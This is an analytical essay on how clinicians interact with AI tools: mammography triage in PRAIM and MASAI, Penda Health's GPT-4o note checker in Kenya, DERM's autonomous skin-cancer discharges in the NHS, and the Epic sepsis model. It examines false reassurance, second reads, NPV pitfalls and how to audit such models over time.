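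Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and the study could not determine what happened to those women. Some rejections must have spared healthy women more tests, but others may have sent women home with cancers that the software had marked. If cancer was as common among rejected alerts as among accepted ones, about 219 women were sent home with cancer. If it was a tenth as common, about 22 were. The true number is probably closer to 22, because radiologists had looked at the marked area before rejecting the alert.

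Eisemann and colleagues planned to resolve this with two to three years of follow-up. The last women in the study were screened in February 2023, but the follow-up results don't seem to have appeared yet.

### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

The alert protects women when a radiologist makes a mistake, but the tag can lead a radiologist to repeat the model's mistake. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Part of this difference is harmless, because a plainly normal mammogram takes less time to read. The researchers couldn't time readings in the control group, so nobody knows how long radiologists would have spent on the same images without the tag.

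The software also rated the control group's examinations but displayed those ratings only in its own viewer. This makes it possible to compare what happened to women the software rated normal in each group.

| Per 10,000 examinations that the software rated normal | AI group (154,891 examinations) | Control group (107,164 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus conferences | 519 | 509 |
| Recalls | 123 | 108 |
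| Biopsies | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The last row represents 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36, so about 16 women may have missed a diagnosis because of the tag. Reduced scrutiny could explain this gap, but with only 45 cancers in total, a gap this wide would arise by chance roughly one time in 20.

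Radiologists in the AI group sent almost the same share of these women to a consensus conference as those in the other group, and recalled slightly more. The AI group fell behind only at the biopsy stage. This doesn't fit a simple story of radiologists skimming the tagged images, which should have led them to send fewer women to a conference. Perhaps they flagged as many images as they would have without the tag but overlooked the subtle ones that turned out to be cancer. The tag might also have reassured the doctors who decided whom to biopsy, if they knew about it. Or the women in the two groups may have differed from the start.

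That last possibility is a real problem because the tag influenced which software radiologists used. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, which could list them separately for quick reading, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software could enlarge all four images at once, and because comparing notes at a consensus conference was easier if everyone had used the same viewer. The researchers learned of this habit only during the study. It left the control group with a larger share of the difficult examinations. In that group, 53.3% of women had a normal rating, compared with 59.4% in the AI group.

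To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given the rating and the pair of readers. After this correction, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women. Before the correction, the difference in detection was much smaller (6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without), and radiologists recalled more women when using AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4).

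The figures in the table are raw counts. Sorting by tag can't by itself explain the gap in cancers, because every examination in the table had the same rating. But a radiologist could have opened a tagged examination, noticed something odd and switched to her usual software to mark it. If her colleague wasn't using Vara's viewer either, a likely cancer would have moved into the control group. Some pairs of readers also used Vara's viewer much more than others, and these pairs may have worked at sites that biopsied women more or less readily. The gap is therefore a reason to look for reduced scrutiny, but it doesn't prove that scrutiny fell.

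Even if reassurance caused the whole gap, the 16 lost diagnoses would be far fewer than the 204 cancers that followed accepted alerts. But a screening programme could keep the alerts and turn off the tag, giving up some of the time the tag saves. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied a similar arrangement at six German sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram and the software analysed it independently.

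Staff shortages give screening programmes a reason to use fewer human readers. Alexander Katalinic, PRAIM's senior author, suggested that AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for tagged mammograms, according to Inside Precision Medicine. If one reader remained, she would have no colleague to catch what she missed.

### Why interval cancers matter

A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer women go without care. In PRAIM, the corrected rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4. Some of these growths would never have made the woman ill, so treating them doesn't help her, but finding them still raises the detection rate.

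Interval cancers are a better test. These are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the software or the radiologists who cleared her, so a programme can't improve its figures by reading scans less carefully.

The interval cancer rate is an imperfect measure of missed cancers. Some interval cancers were invisible or didn't exist on the day of the screen, so some would occur even if readers made no mistakes. A slow-growing tumour that a reader missed may also cause no symptoms until the next screen finds it, and it then counts as a detection.

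*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancers for MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Random assignment removes the selection problem in PRAIM. When AuntMinnieEurope covered the trial in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

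*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical. In the AI group, the software sent lower-risk examinations to one radiologist and higher-risk examinations to two. It also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. If the software underrated a cancer, the woman could lose her second reader, and the remaining radiologist may well have guessed that the software had rated the examination as lower risk.

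The table converts the interval cancer rates into numbers of women, using the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
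| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20%, so the trial had to show with the usual statistical confidence that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly passed. The result is compatible with anything from a substantial fall in interval cancers to a small rise. At the worst end of the range reported in The ASCO Post, AI-supported screening would cause one additional interval cancer for about every 3,600 women.

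The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here counts only interval cancers as missed, which implies that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. They therefore found about 76 more cancers with AI but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Most of the other 65 were presumably slow-growing cancers that would have been found later or never caused harm.

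This is still a good result for a design that gave some women one reader instead of two. If low scores had caused radiologists to miss many dangerous cancers that double reading would have caught, the interval cancer rate should have clearly risen, unless a similar number of gains elsewhere had offset the misses.

### What an average can hide

As in the earlier calculations, a net gain can hide losses. Suppose, in one invented account of the trial, that the software helped radiologists find 11 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers, and harmed nobody. The number of interval cancers would fall from 93 to 82. Now suppose that it helped them find 40 such cancers, but gave a low score to 29 other women whose tumours two unaided readers would have caught. A single radiologist, reassured by the score, sent each of these women home. The number would again fall from 93 to 82.

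The trial can't distinguish between these accounts. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but each woman had only one kind of screening, so the trial can't show what would have happened to her in the other group. A health service could reasonably prefer AI-supported screening under either account. Under the second, it would also have 29 women to learn from, and could perhaps protect others like them by giving some low-scoring examinations a second reader.

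Researchers could look for such women by running the software on the control group's old mammograms, as PRAIM did with its own control group, and picking out the examinations in both groups that it rates low-risk. If interval cancers are more common after these examinations in the AI group than in the control group, the low scores or the missing second reader probably did harm. Researchers could also take the screening mammograms of women in the AI group who later had interval cancers, mix them with ordinary ones, and show them to radiologists without AI output, much as Alberdi and colleagues did with cancers that older software had missed.

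Both PRAIM and MASAI also began when radiologists had little or no experience with the software. Eisemann and colleagues note that radiologists may use it differently as they become familiar with it.

### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

Screening checks for one disease, whereas a clinician in primary care can go wrong by leaving out a question, an examination or a test, as the bus driver's GP did.

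Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officer's notes each time she finishes a section, such as the examination or the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means it has advice, which she can choose to open, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. She has to acknowledge the red pop-up but can carry on without changing anything.

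Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says he would have gone home without the alert. The model had no more information than she did, but it led her to gather a new fact. A similar prompt might have led the bus driver's GP to weigh him.

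Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 of the clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts they would have seen.

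OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and helped to analyse the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised on the tool's further development. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their scores.

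These physicians rated 5,666 visits, mostly from the second phase of the study. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, a drop from about 35% of visits to about 29%, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the physicians judged the written notes, and the tool led clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

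### Ignored alerts and green ticks

In the first weeks, clinicians largely ignored the red alerts, and 35% to 40% of visits ended with one unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Some clinicians didn't see the alert in time because the system was slow, and others had already told the patient what would happen next. Penda then fixed the delays, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

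That fall doesn't prove that patients got better care, since a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by rewording her notes. But the reduction in diagnostic errors was also larger after the coaching began (16%, compared with 6% in the first month), so at least some of the fall probably reflected better care.

Clinicians are sometimes right to ignore the tool. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. Their panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

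A green tick, the tool's version of "clear", meant a lower risk of diagnostic error but did not rule it out. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the model's final verdict on the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red. The colour was little guide to whether clinicians had chosen the right tests, since physicians found errors in that choice in 31% of visits that ended in green and 29% of those that ended in red.

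A clinician who forgot an important test could thus have seen a green tick and felt reassured. Penda added the tick because without it clinicians kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Shadow mode could help show whether the tick makes clinicians less careful. Researchers could compare later errors between clinicians who saw the tick and those who didn't, in visits where the model's first rating was green.

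### What happened to the patients

Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit to ask how they were, and fewer than four in ten answered. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, because those who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

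Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the model had raised alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had acted on them. One concerned a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The model had recommended checking the baby's breathing again and giving oxygen, but red alerts didn't always appear early in the study, when this happened, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the model had raised several alerts that the clinician could not see.

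In three more of the AI group's reports, the model failed to suggest a safer course. These involved a child with a misdiagnosed stomach ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician overlooked. The reviewers counted these cases as limitations of the tool, not as harm from it. This is reasonable if the clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the tool. But if a green tick had stopped one of them from checking again, this classification would have hidden the tool's part in the mistake, as Karraz and Shahin warn.

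A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025, and its results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but, according to the paper, had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

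Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, without mentioning that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

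Clinicians in the trial had no special incentive to follow the alerts. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choices justified in only 284 cases. The larger problem with red alerts in these clinics seems to have been underreliance, as Gaube and colleagues would expect, but the review didn't measure how often clinicians trusted a wrong green tick.

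Some of the trial's other results could be signs of false reassurance. Clinicians with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%) and made fewer new diagnoses of high blood pressure (4.7% compared with 5.5%). The blood pressure difference could be chance, and so could the diabetes difference, since the trial compared many outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool moved some patients from "at risk" of diabetes to "already diabetic", which would be an improvement. Neither disease would usually cause a treatment failure within 14 days, so the main outcome would not have shown an effect on either.

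The trial was too small to reliably detect anything less than a halving of treatment failures. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died, far too few to show whether the tool prevents or causes serious harm. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

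## Services in which the model can discharge the patient

In the German, Swedish and Kenyan studies, a clinician still assessed every patient or image. NHS hospitals in England are now allowed to let a model rule out skin cancer without a dermatologist looking at the case. The model, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), is made by the London company Skin Analytics. Many hospitals have had a dermatologist review DERM's discharges, and those reviews are the main evidence of what the model would miss on its own.

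### From referral to discharge

An invented patient, a 58-year-old gardener, has a dark mole on his calf. His GP refers him to the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, which should diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. The pathway is crowded. NICE, which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% of these are urgent, and only 6% of the urgent ones turn out to be skin cancer.

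The gardener first has his mole photographed at an imaging hub, with a smartphone and a special magnifying lens. DERM can't assess some lesions, such as those on the palms, soles or nails, or those obscured by hair. DERM gives the mole one of seven labels. Three are cancers (melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma), three are pre-cancerous or suspicious growths, and the last is "benign". If the mole has features of more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious.

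If DERM gives any label except "benign", his pictures go to an NHS dermatologist, who decides what to do next. If the label is "benign" and the hospital uses DERM autonomously, he leaves the urgent pathway with his result and advice to seek help if the mole changes. If the hospital uses a second read, a dermatologist looks at the pictures first. According to NICE's committee papers, Skin Analytics pays this dermatologist. She can approve the discharge or overturn it. If she overturns it, a dermatologist at the hospital trust reviews the case.

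Thomas and colleagues (2023) followed cases along this route at two trusts. The table gives their figures for the later of two versions of DERM, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, an independent review for NICE by Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026).

| Of every 100 cases | Birmingham | West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed by DERM | 25 | 17 |
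| DERM: suspicious | 44 | 62 |
| DERM: benign, second reader agreed | 19 | 11 |
| DERM: benign, second reader overturned | 12 | 11 |
| Cancers found among those DERM called benign | 0 | 0 |

The second readers blocked between 40% and 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, and biopsies found no cancer in any of these patients.

### What it costs to find one cancer

A larger evaluation did find some. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises a study, commissioned by the Department of Health and Social Care, of 9,649 patients at four NHS sites. Second readers overturned 754 (36%) of DERM's proposed discharges, which implies that DERM proposed about 2,094.

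| | In the evaluation | Per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Second reads | about 2,094 | about 299 |
| Overturned discharges | 754 | about 108 |
| Of these, discharged by trust dermatologists | 307 | about 44 |
| Of these, not discharged | 447 | about 64 |
| Cancers | 7 | 1 |

Most of the seven cancers were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and seldom spread. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so finding each cancer cost about £5,100 in fees, excluding appointments and biopsies. Because there were only seven cancers, the true number of overturned discharges per cancer could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 50 to about 270.

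The evaluators call the second read "risk averse", which seems fair, since trust dermatologists sent home 41% of the patients it had held back from discharge. But they kept the other 59% (447 patients), some of whom may have needed treatment for something other than cancer. Counting only cancers leaves out any such benefit of the second read.

The number of cancers may also be too low. Walton and colleagues used company data from two trusts to estimate that DERM alone would discharge 52% of lesions. Wrongly discharged cancers would make up 0.8% of all lesions, or about one in 65 discharges. At that rate, the 2,094 proposed discharges would have contained about 32 cancers. Walton and colleagues appear to include Bowen's disease, an early growth confined to the skin's surface layer, and their sample was different, but it isn't clear that this explains the whole gap. If a second reader caught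 all 32, the number of overturned discharges per cancer caught would fall to about 24.

The economic results need similar caution. In the evaluation's cost-benefit analysis, DERM in hospital pathways returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In the community pathway, removing the second read would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00. A separate analysis that also counted patients' health found slightly better results without the second read at every site, but the evaluators had little data on the impact of missed cancers and described that analysis as broadly inconclusive. An analysis with so little data on missed cancers will tend to undervalue the second read, which is meant to catch them.

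### Patients who come back

The evaluators also looked at patients who returned within six months, and found no evidence that the second readers had wrongly approved a discharge. This is weak reassurance, because a basal cell carcinoma may hardly change in six months, and a patient whose hospital has just told him his mole is harmless has good reason to ignore it for a while.

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper on DERM, suggests how long discharged patients can take to return. It describes 24 lesions that patients brought back after an assessment by DERM and discharge by a dermatologist. They returned after an average of 16 months. Eleven of the 24 lesions were cancers, including one melanoma. The white paper's main dataset covers assessments from April 2022 to January 2024, so it would miss anyone who takes three years to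 return.

A patient's return doesn't prove that the discharge was wrong. Seven of the 24 lesions had a biopsy both times, with a benign result first and a suspicious one later, so some lesions may have changed in between. A better test would be to follow every discharged patient for several years through national cancer records, as screening programmes do to count interval cancers. Even then, researchers would need to judge which cancers were visible in the original picture.

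### An NPV of 99.8%

The white paper also calculates that DERM has an NPV of 99.8% for melanoma. It puts the NPV of dermatologists who see patients in person at 98.9%, based on two studies in which melanoma was about as common. It proposes 99% as a safety target for AI.

Melanoma is rare even on the urgent pathway, making up 835 of the 33,693 lesions in the data, so these numbers are less demanding than they sound. The table compares DERM with a policy of calling every lesion "not melanoma" and with an invented model that only just meets the target while clearing the same number of healthy lesions as DERM.

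| | DERM | Every lesion cleared | Model that just meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas called "not melanoma" | 59 | 835 | 271 |
| Sensitivity | 92.9% | 0% | 67.5% |
| NPV | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

A model could therefore miss nearly a third of melanomas and still pass. A model that cleared everyone would fall short of the target by only 1.5 percentage points.

The 99.8% also doesn't measure discharges, because it counts as "negative" any lesion that DERM did not label as melanoma, including those that it labelled as another cancer and sent to a dermatologist. That happened to 19 of the 59 missed melanomas. DERM flagged none of the other 40 for review, so if it had worked alone, it would have discharged about one melanoma patient in 21. That figure is more useful than the NPV to a hospital deciding whether to let DERM discharge patients. Of these 40 melanomas, 25 were in situ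 or lentigo maligna, which are early forms, but one was nodular, a type that tends to grow quickly.

Even the resulting sensitivity of about 95% may be an overestimate. Walton and colleagues point out that in the DERM studies, patients discharged by a dermatologist had no further tests. If DERM and the dermatologist both cleared a melanoma, it would count as a correct result. If the white paper's data included 40 such melanomas, the share of melanomas that DERM sent for review would fall from 95% to 91%, but the NPV would only fall from 99.8% to 99.6%.

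The newest figures come from Skin Analytics itself. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 90,236 lesions with a known outcome, from patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% depending on the type of lesion. The NPV was 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. The figure for all skin cancers is more impressive, because about 11% of the lesions were cancers, so clearing every lesion would have given an NPV of 89%.

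McLauchlan and colleagues had a dermatologist give every lesion a second read to avoid verification bias, the distortion from checking some results more thoroughly than others. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, because a dermatologist may miss the same melanomas as DERM.

DERM looks less accurate in direct comparisons with dermatologists than the two NPVs suggest, but the results are not alarming. NICE describes two such studies. In the first, DERM detected 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images detected 97%. In the second, DERM detected 96% and dermatologists who saw patients in person detected 93.8%. Neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the second study, DERM correctly cleared only 45% of lesions that were not cancer, compared with 77% for the dermatologists. At that setting, it would miss few cancers but send many more healthy people for review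 than the dermatologists would.

### What NICE and NHS England advise

NICE's committee first recommended only more research. In its final guidance of May 2025, it allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence, after which NICE will decide again. Hospitals may use it with or without a second read. To reduce the risk of missed or delayed cancer diagnoses, NICE asks for regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy and for a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. It also asks for further safeguards where necessary, which can include the same review for other patients.

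Lay members of the committee worried about early use without a professional's review, because a missed skin cancer can be fatal. Clinical experts were concerned that DERM recognises only a limited set of harmless lesions, and that a patient who doesn't have cancer may still have a painful skin condition. A dermatologist might have treated that condition at the first appointment, but a patient who leaves the urgent pathway after a correct "no cancer" result may have to wait for a routine one.

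NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, its response to NICE, goes further towards autonomous use. It suggests that a hospital consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Patients should first get information about DERM and give their consent. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* dates the updated advice to December 2025 and says 25 NHS organisations use DERM.

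Local confidence is a rather loose test. A hospital can learn fairly quickly whether its staff take good pictures and exclude the right lesions, which Skin Analytics describes as the purpose of the early period. It can't learn much about missed cancers in that period. At the evaluation's rate, second readers would find about three missed cancers in 900 reads. If DERM missed twice as many at one hospital, they would find about six, a difference that chance could easily produce.

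### Patients with black or brown skin

NHS England wants hospitals to keep the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. DERM has not performed worse in this group so far, but there have been too few cancers in the group to be sure. Stakeholders told NICE that less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK are in Black and Asian people.

Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types on a standard six-point scale. Only three were cancers or pre-cancers, and DERM correctly referred all of them. A model that caught just 70% of such lesions would still refer all three about a third of the time. Because cancer was so rare in this group, a high NPV would not show that the model catches it reliably.

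The second read may be a weaker safeguard for these patients than for others. Skin Analytics told NICE that healthcare professionals are also less accurate on lesions in people from these ethnic groups. If so, the second reader is more likely to repeat DERM's mistake. It still seems right to keep the second read, because two uncertain checks are better than one and the extra work is small. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, and that this affects about 2% to 4% of patients.

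### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argue that when clinicians and models work together, the arrangement often exposes the weaknesses of both. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes their editorial in the journal Radiology. The two think that radiologists can't tell when to trust the model and therefore rely on it too much or too little. Radiology Today quotes Rajpurkar as saying that AI assistance often performs worse than people expect, and that clinicians and AI should instead handle different tasks or different cases.

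The scientists quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* propose three ways to divide work between radiologists and models. In the first, the model prepares material, such as a summary of the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the model then drafts the report. In the third, the hospital divides cases by difficulty, so a model might clear normal scans alone and pass only abnormal ones to a radiologist. The scientists say that merging the work of radiologist and model can lead to automation bias and "automation neglect", their term for underreliance.

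The third proposal applies directly to discharges. A clinician who approves nearly every "clear" result from the model makes patients wait and adds little safety. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* adds that radiologists who mostly read normal films may stop looking too soon. It would make more sense to let the model act alone where it has a good record, and to have clinicians use the time saved on patients for whom it does badly.

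DERM's second readers, however, show little automation bias. They know that DERM has classified each lesion as benign, yet they overturned more than a third of its discharges. The likelier problem is that a second reader risks her reputation if she misses a melanoma but loses nothing if she refers a harmless mole.

Her caution uses money and appointments that could go to other patients. Skin Analytics estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 second reads, which would find about 12 cancers at the evaluation's rate. If the trust gave the 900 appointments to other urgent patients, and 6% of them had skin cancer, dermatologists would see about 54 people with cancer sooner. This is the strongest argument for removing the second read, although it relies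 on the company's own estimate. The two groups are also not quite comparable, because the 54 would eventually see a dermatologist anyway, while many of the 12 would go home believing they were well without the second read.

### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are another obvious candidate for case allocation, because there are so many of them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that in the UK a model should report normal X-rays without human input, and that the clinician who ordered the X-ray should be able to ask for a radiologist's review. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

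The evidence so far suggests that the threshold is difficult to choose. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that a model flagged 62 of 64 abnormal films and cleared 346 of 458 normal ones. The model would have removed two-thirds of all the films from the radiologists' workload. But because the sample had only 64 abnormal films, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 89%. The same paper cites a Danish study in which similar software had a sensitivity of 99.1% but cleared only 28% of the normal films. Since only about 28% of the films in that study were normal, the software would have reduced the radiologists' workload by about 8%.

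The option to ask for a radiologist's review is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the clinician doubts the result. The bus driver's GP, who based her decision on a low risk score, might well have accepted a normal X-ray report too. The bus driver would also be less likely to notice the error than the gardener, who can look at his mole.

### The case for keeping the second read

NICE's external reviewers estimate that a second read could raise DERM's sensitivity for cancer from 95% to about 98%, which would mean second readers catch three of every five cancers that DERM misses (s = 0.60). Readers in the mammogram experiments with real software caught only about 21% to 39% of the software's misses. DERM's second readers may do better because every case they see is a proposed discharge, so their only task is to find mistakes. However, the estimate uses data from one area and can't include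 cancers that both DERM and the second reader missed.

A dermatologist can also use information that DERM lacks, since DERM analyses the picture. At one London hospital, patients also fill in a questionnaire at home, according to a case study by Skin Analytics. If the gardener wrote that his mole had started to bleed, a second reader who saw his answers could overturn the discharge even if the picture looked harmless. She couldn't do this if the service showed her only the pictures.

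Clinicians mostly want the second read. Walton and colleagues describe a survey of Leicestershire clinicians in which only 17% of consultants agreed that lesions DERM had classed as benign did not need a dermatologist's review. The survey's response rate is unknown, and consultants have an interest in the outcome. Patients and staff in the four-site evaluation also found the second read reassuring. Reassurance isn't evidence of safety, but a patient who distrusts an automated discharge may go back to the GP, which would use up some of the time DERM had saved.

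The medical article *Beyond autonomy* argues that doctors need AI teammates, not AI doctors, partly because experts who work with AI can abandon their own correct judgements. That risk seems at least as good a reason to separate the roles of doctor and AI. The case for DERM's second readers is stronger than the article's case for AI teammates, because these readers clearly don't defer to the AI.

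The most important reason to keep some second reads is that they reveal DERM's mistakes. Suppose the trusts in the white paper had stopped them, and only 10 of the 40 patients with unflagged melanomas had come back in time to appear in the records. The trusts would have known of 805 melanomas, of which DERM had flagged 795, and its apparent sensitivity would have risen from 95% to 99%. Without second reads, trusts would also find it harder to notice if DERM became less accurate, for instance because a hospital changed its cameras.

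A hospital could keep a dermatologist's second read of DERM's discharges for all patients with black or brown skin and for a random sample of the rest. A one-in-five sample would cut most of the cost, and hospitals that pooled their results could still estimate how often DERM discharges patients who have cancer. But about four in five of the other patients would go without the check, and a few of them would have cancers that a second reader would have caught.

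## Audits of models and clinicians over time

A dermatologist who reviews a sample of DERM's discharges can tell a hospital how often DERM is wrong, as long as she can still judge a mole without it. For other models, researchers have looked at routine records to see how often the model errs and how well clinicians do when it is off.

### A sepsis score and its successor

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, which sells the record software, released the first version in 2018. Andrew Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of cases and that most of its alerts were false, as described earlier. Sánchez also reports a specificity of 83%, which, combined with those figures, implies an alert in about 18% of hospital stays.

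In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each system's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

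| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians first acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

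The new version did better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version developed sepsis. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. Other electronic sepsis alerts have had sensitivities from 10% to 100% in emergency departments, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

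Even at the study's thresholds, about 2,960 of the 7,401 patients with sepsis had no alert before they met the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was ready, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If these patients count as missed, the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's patients with sepsis.

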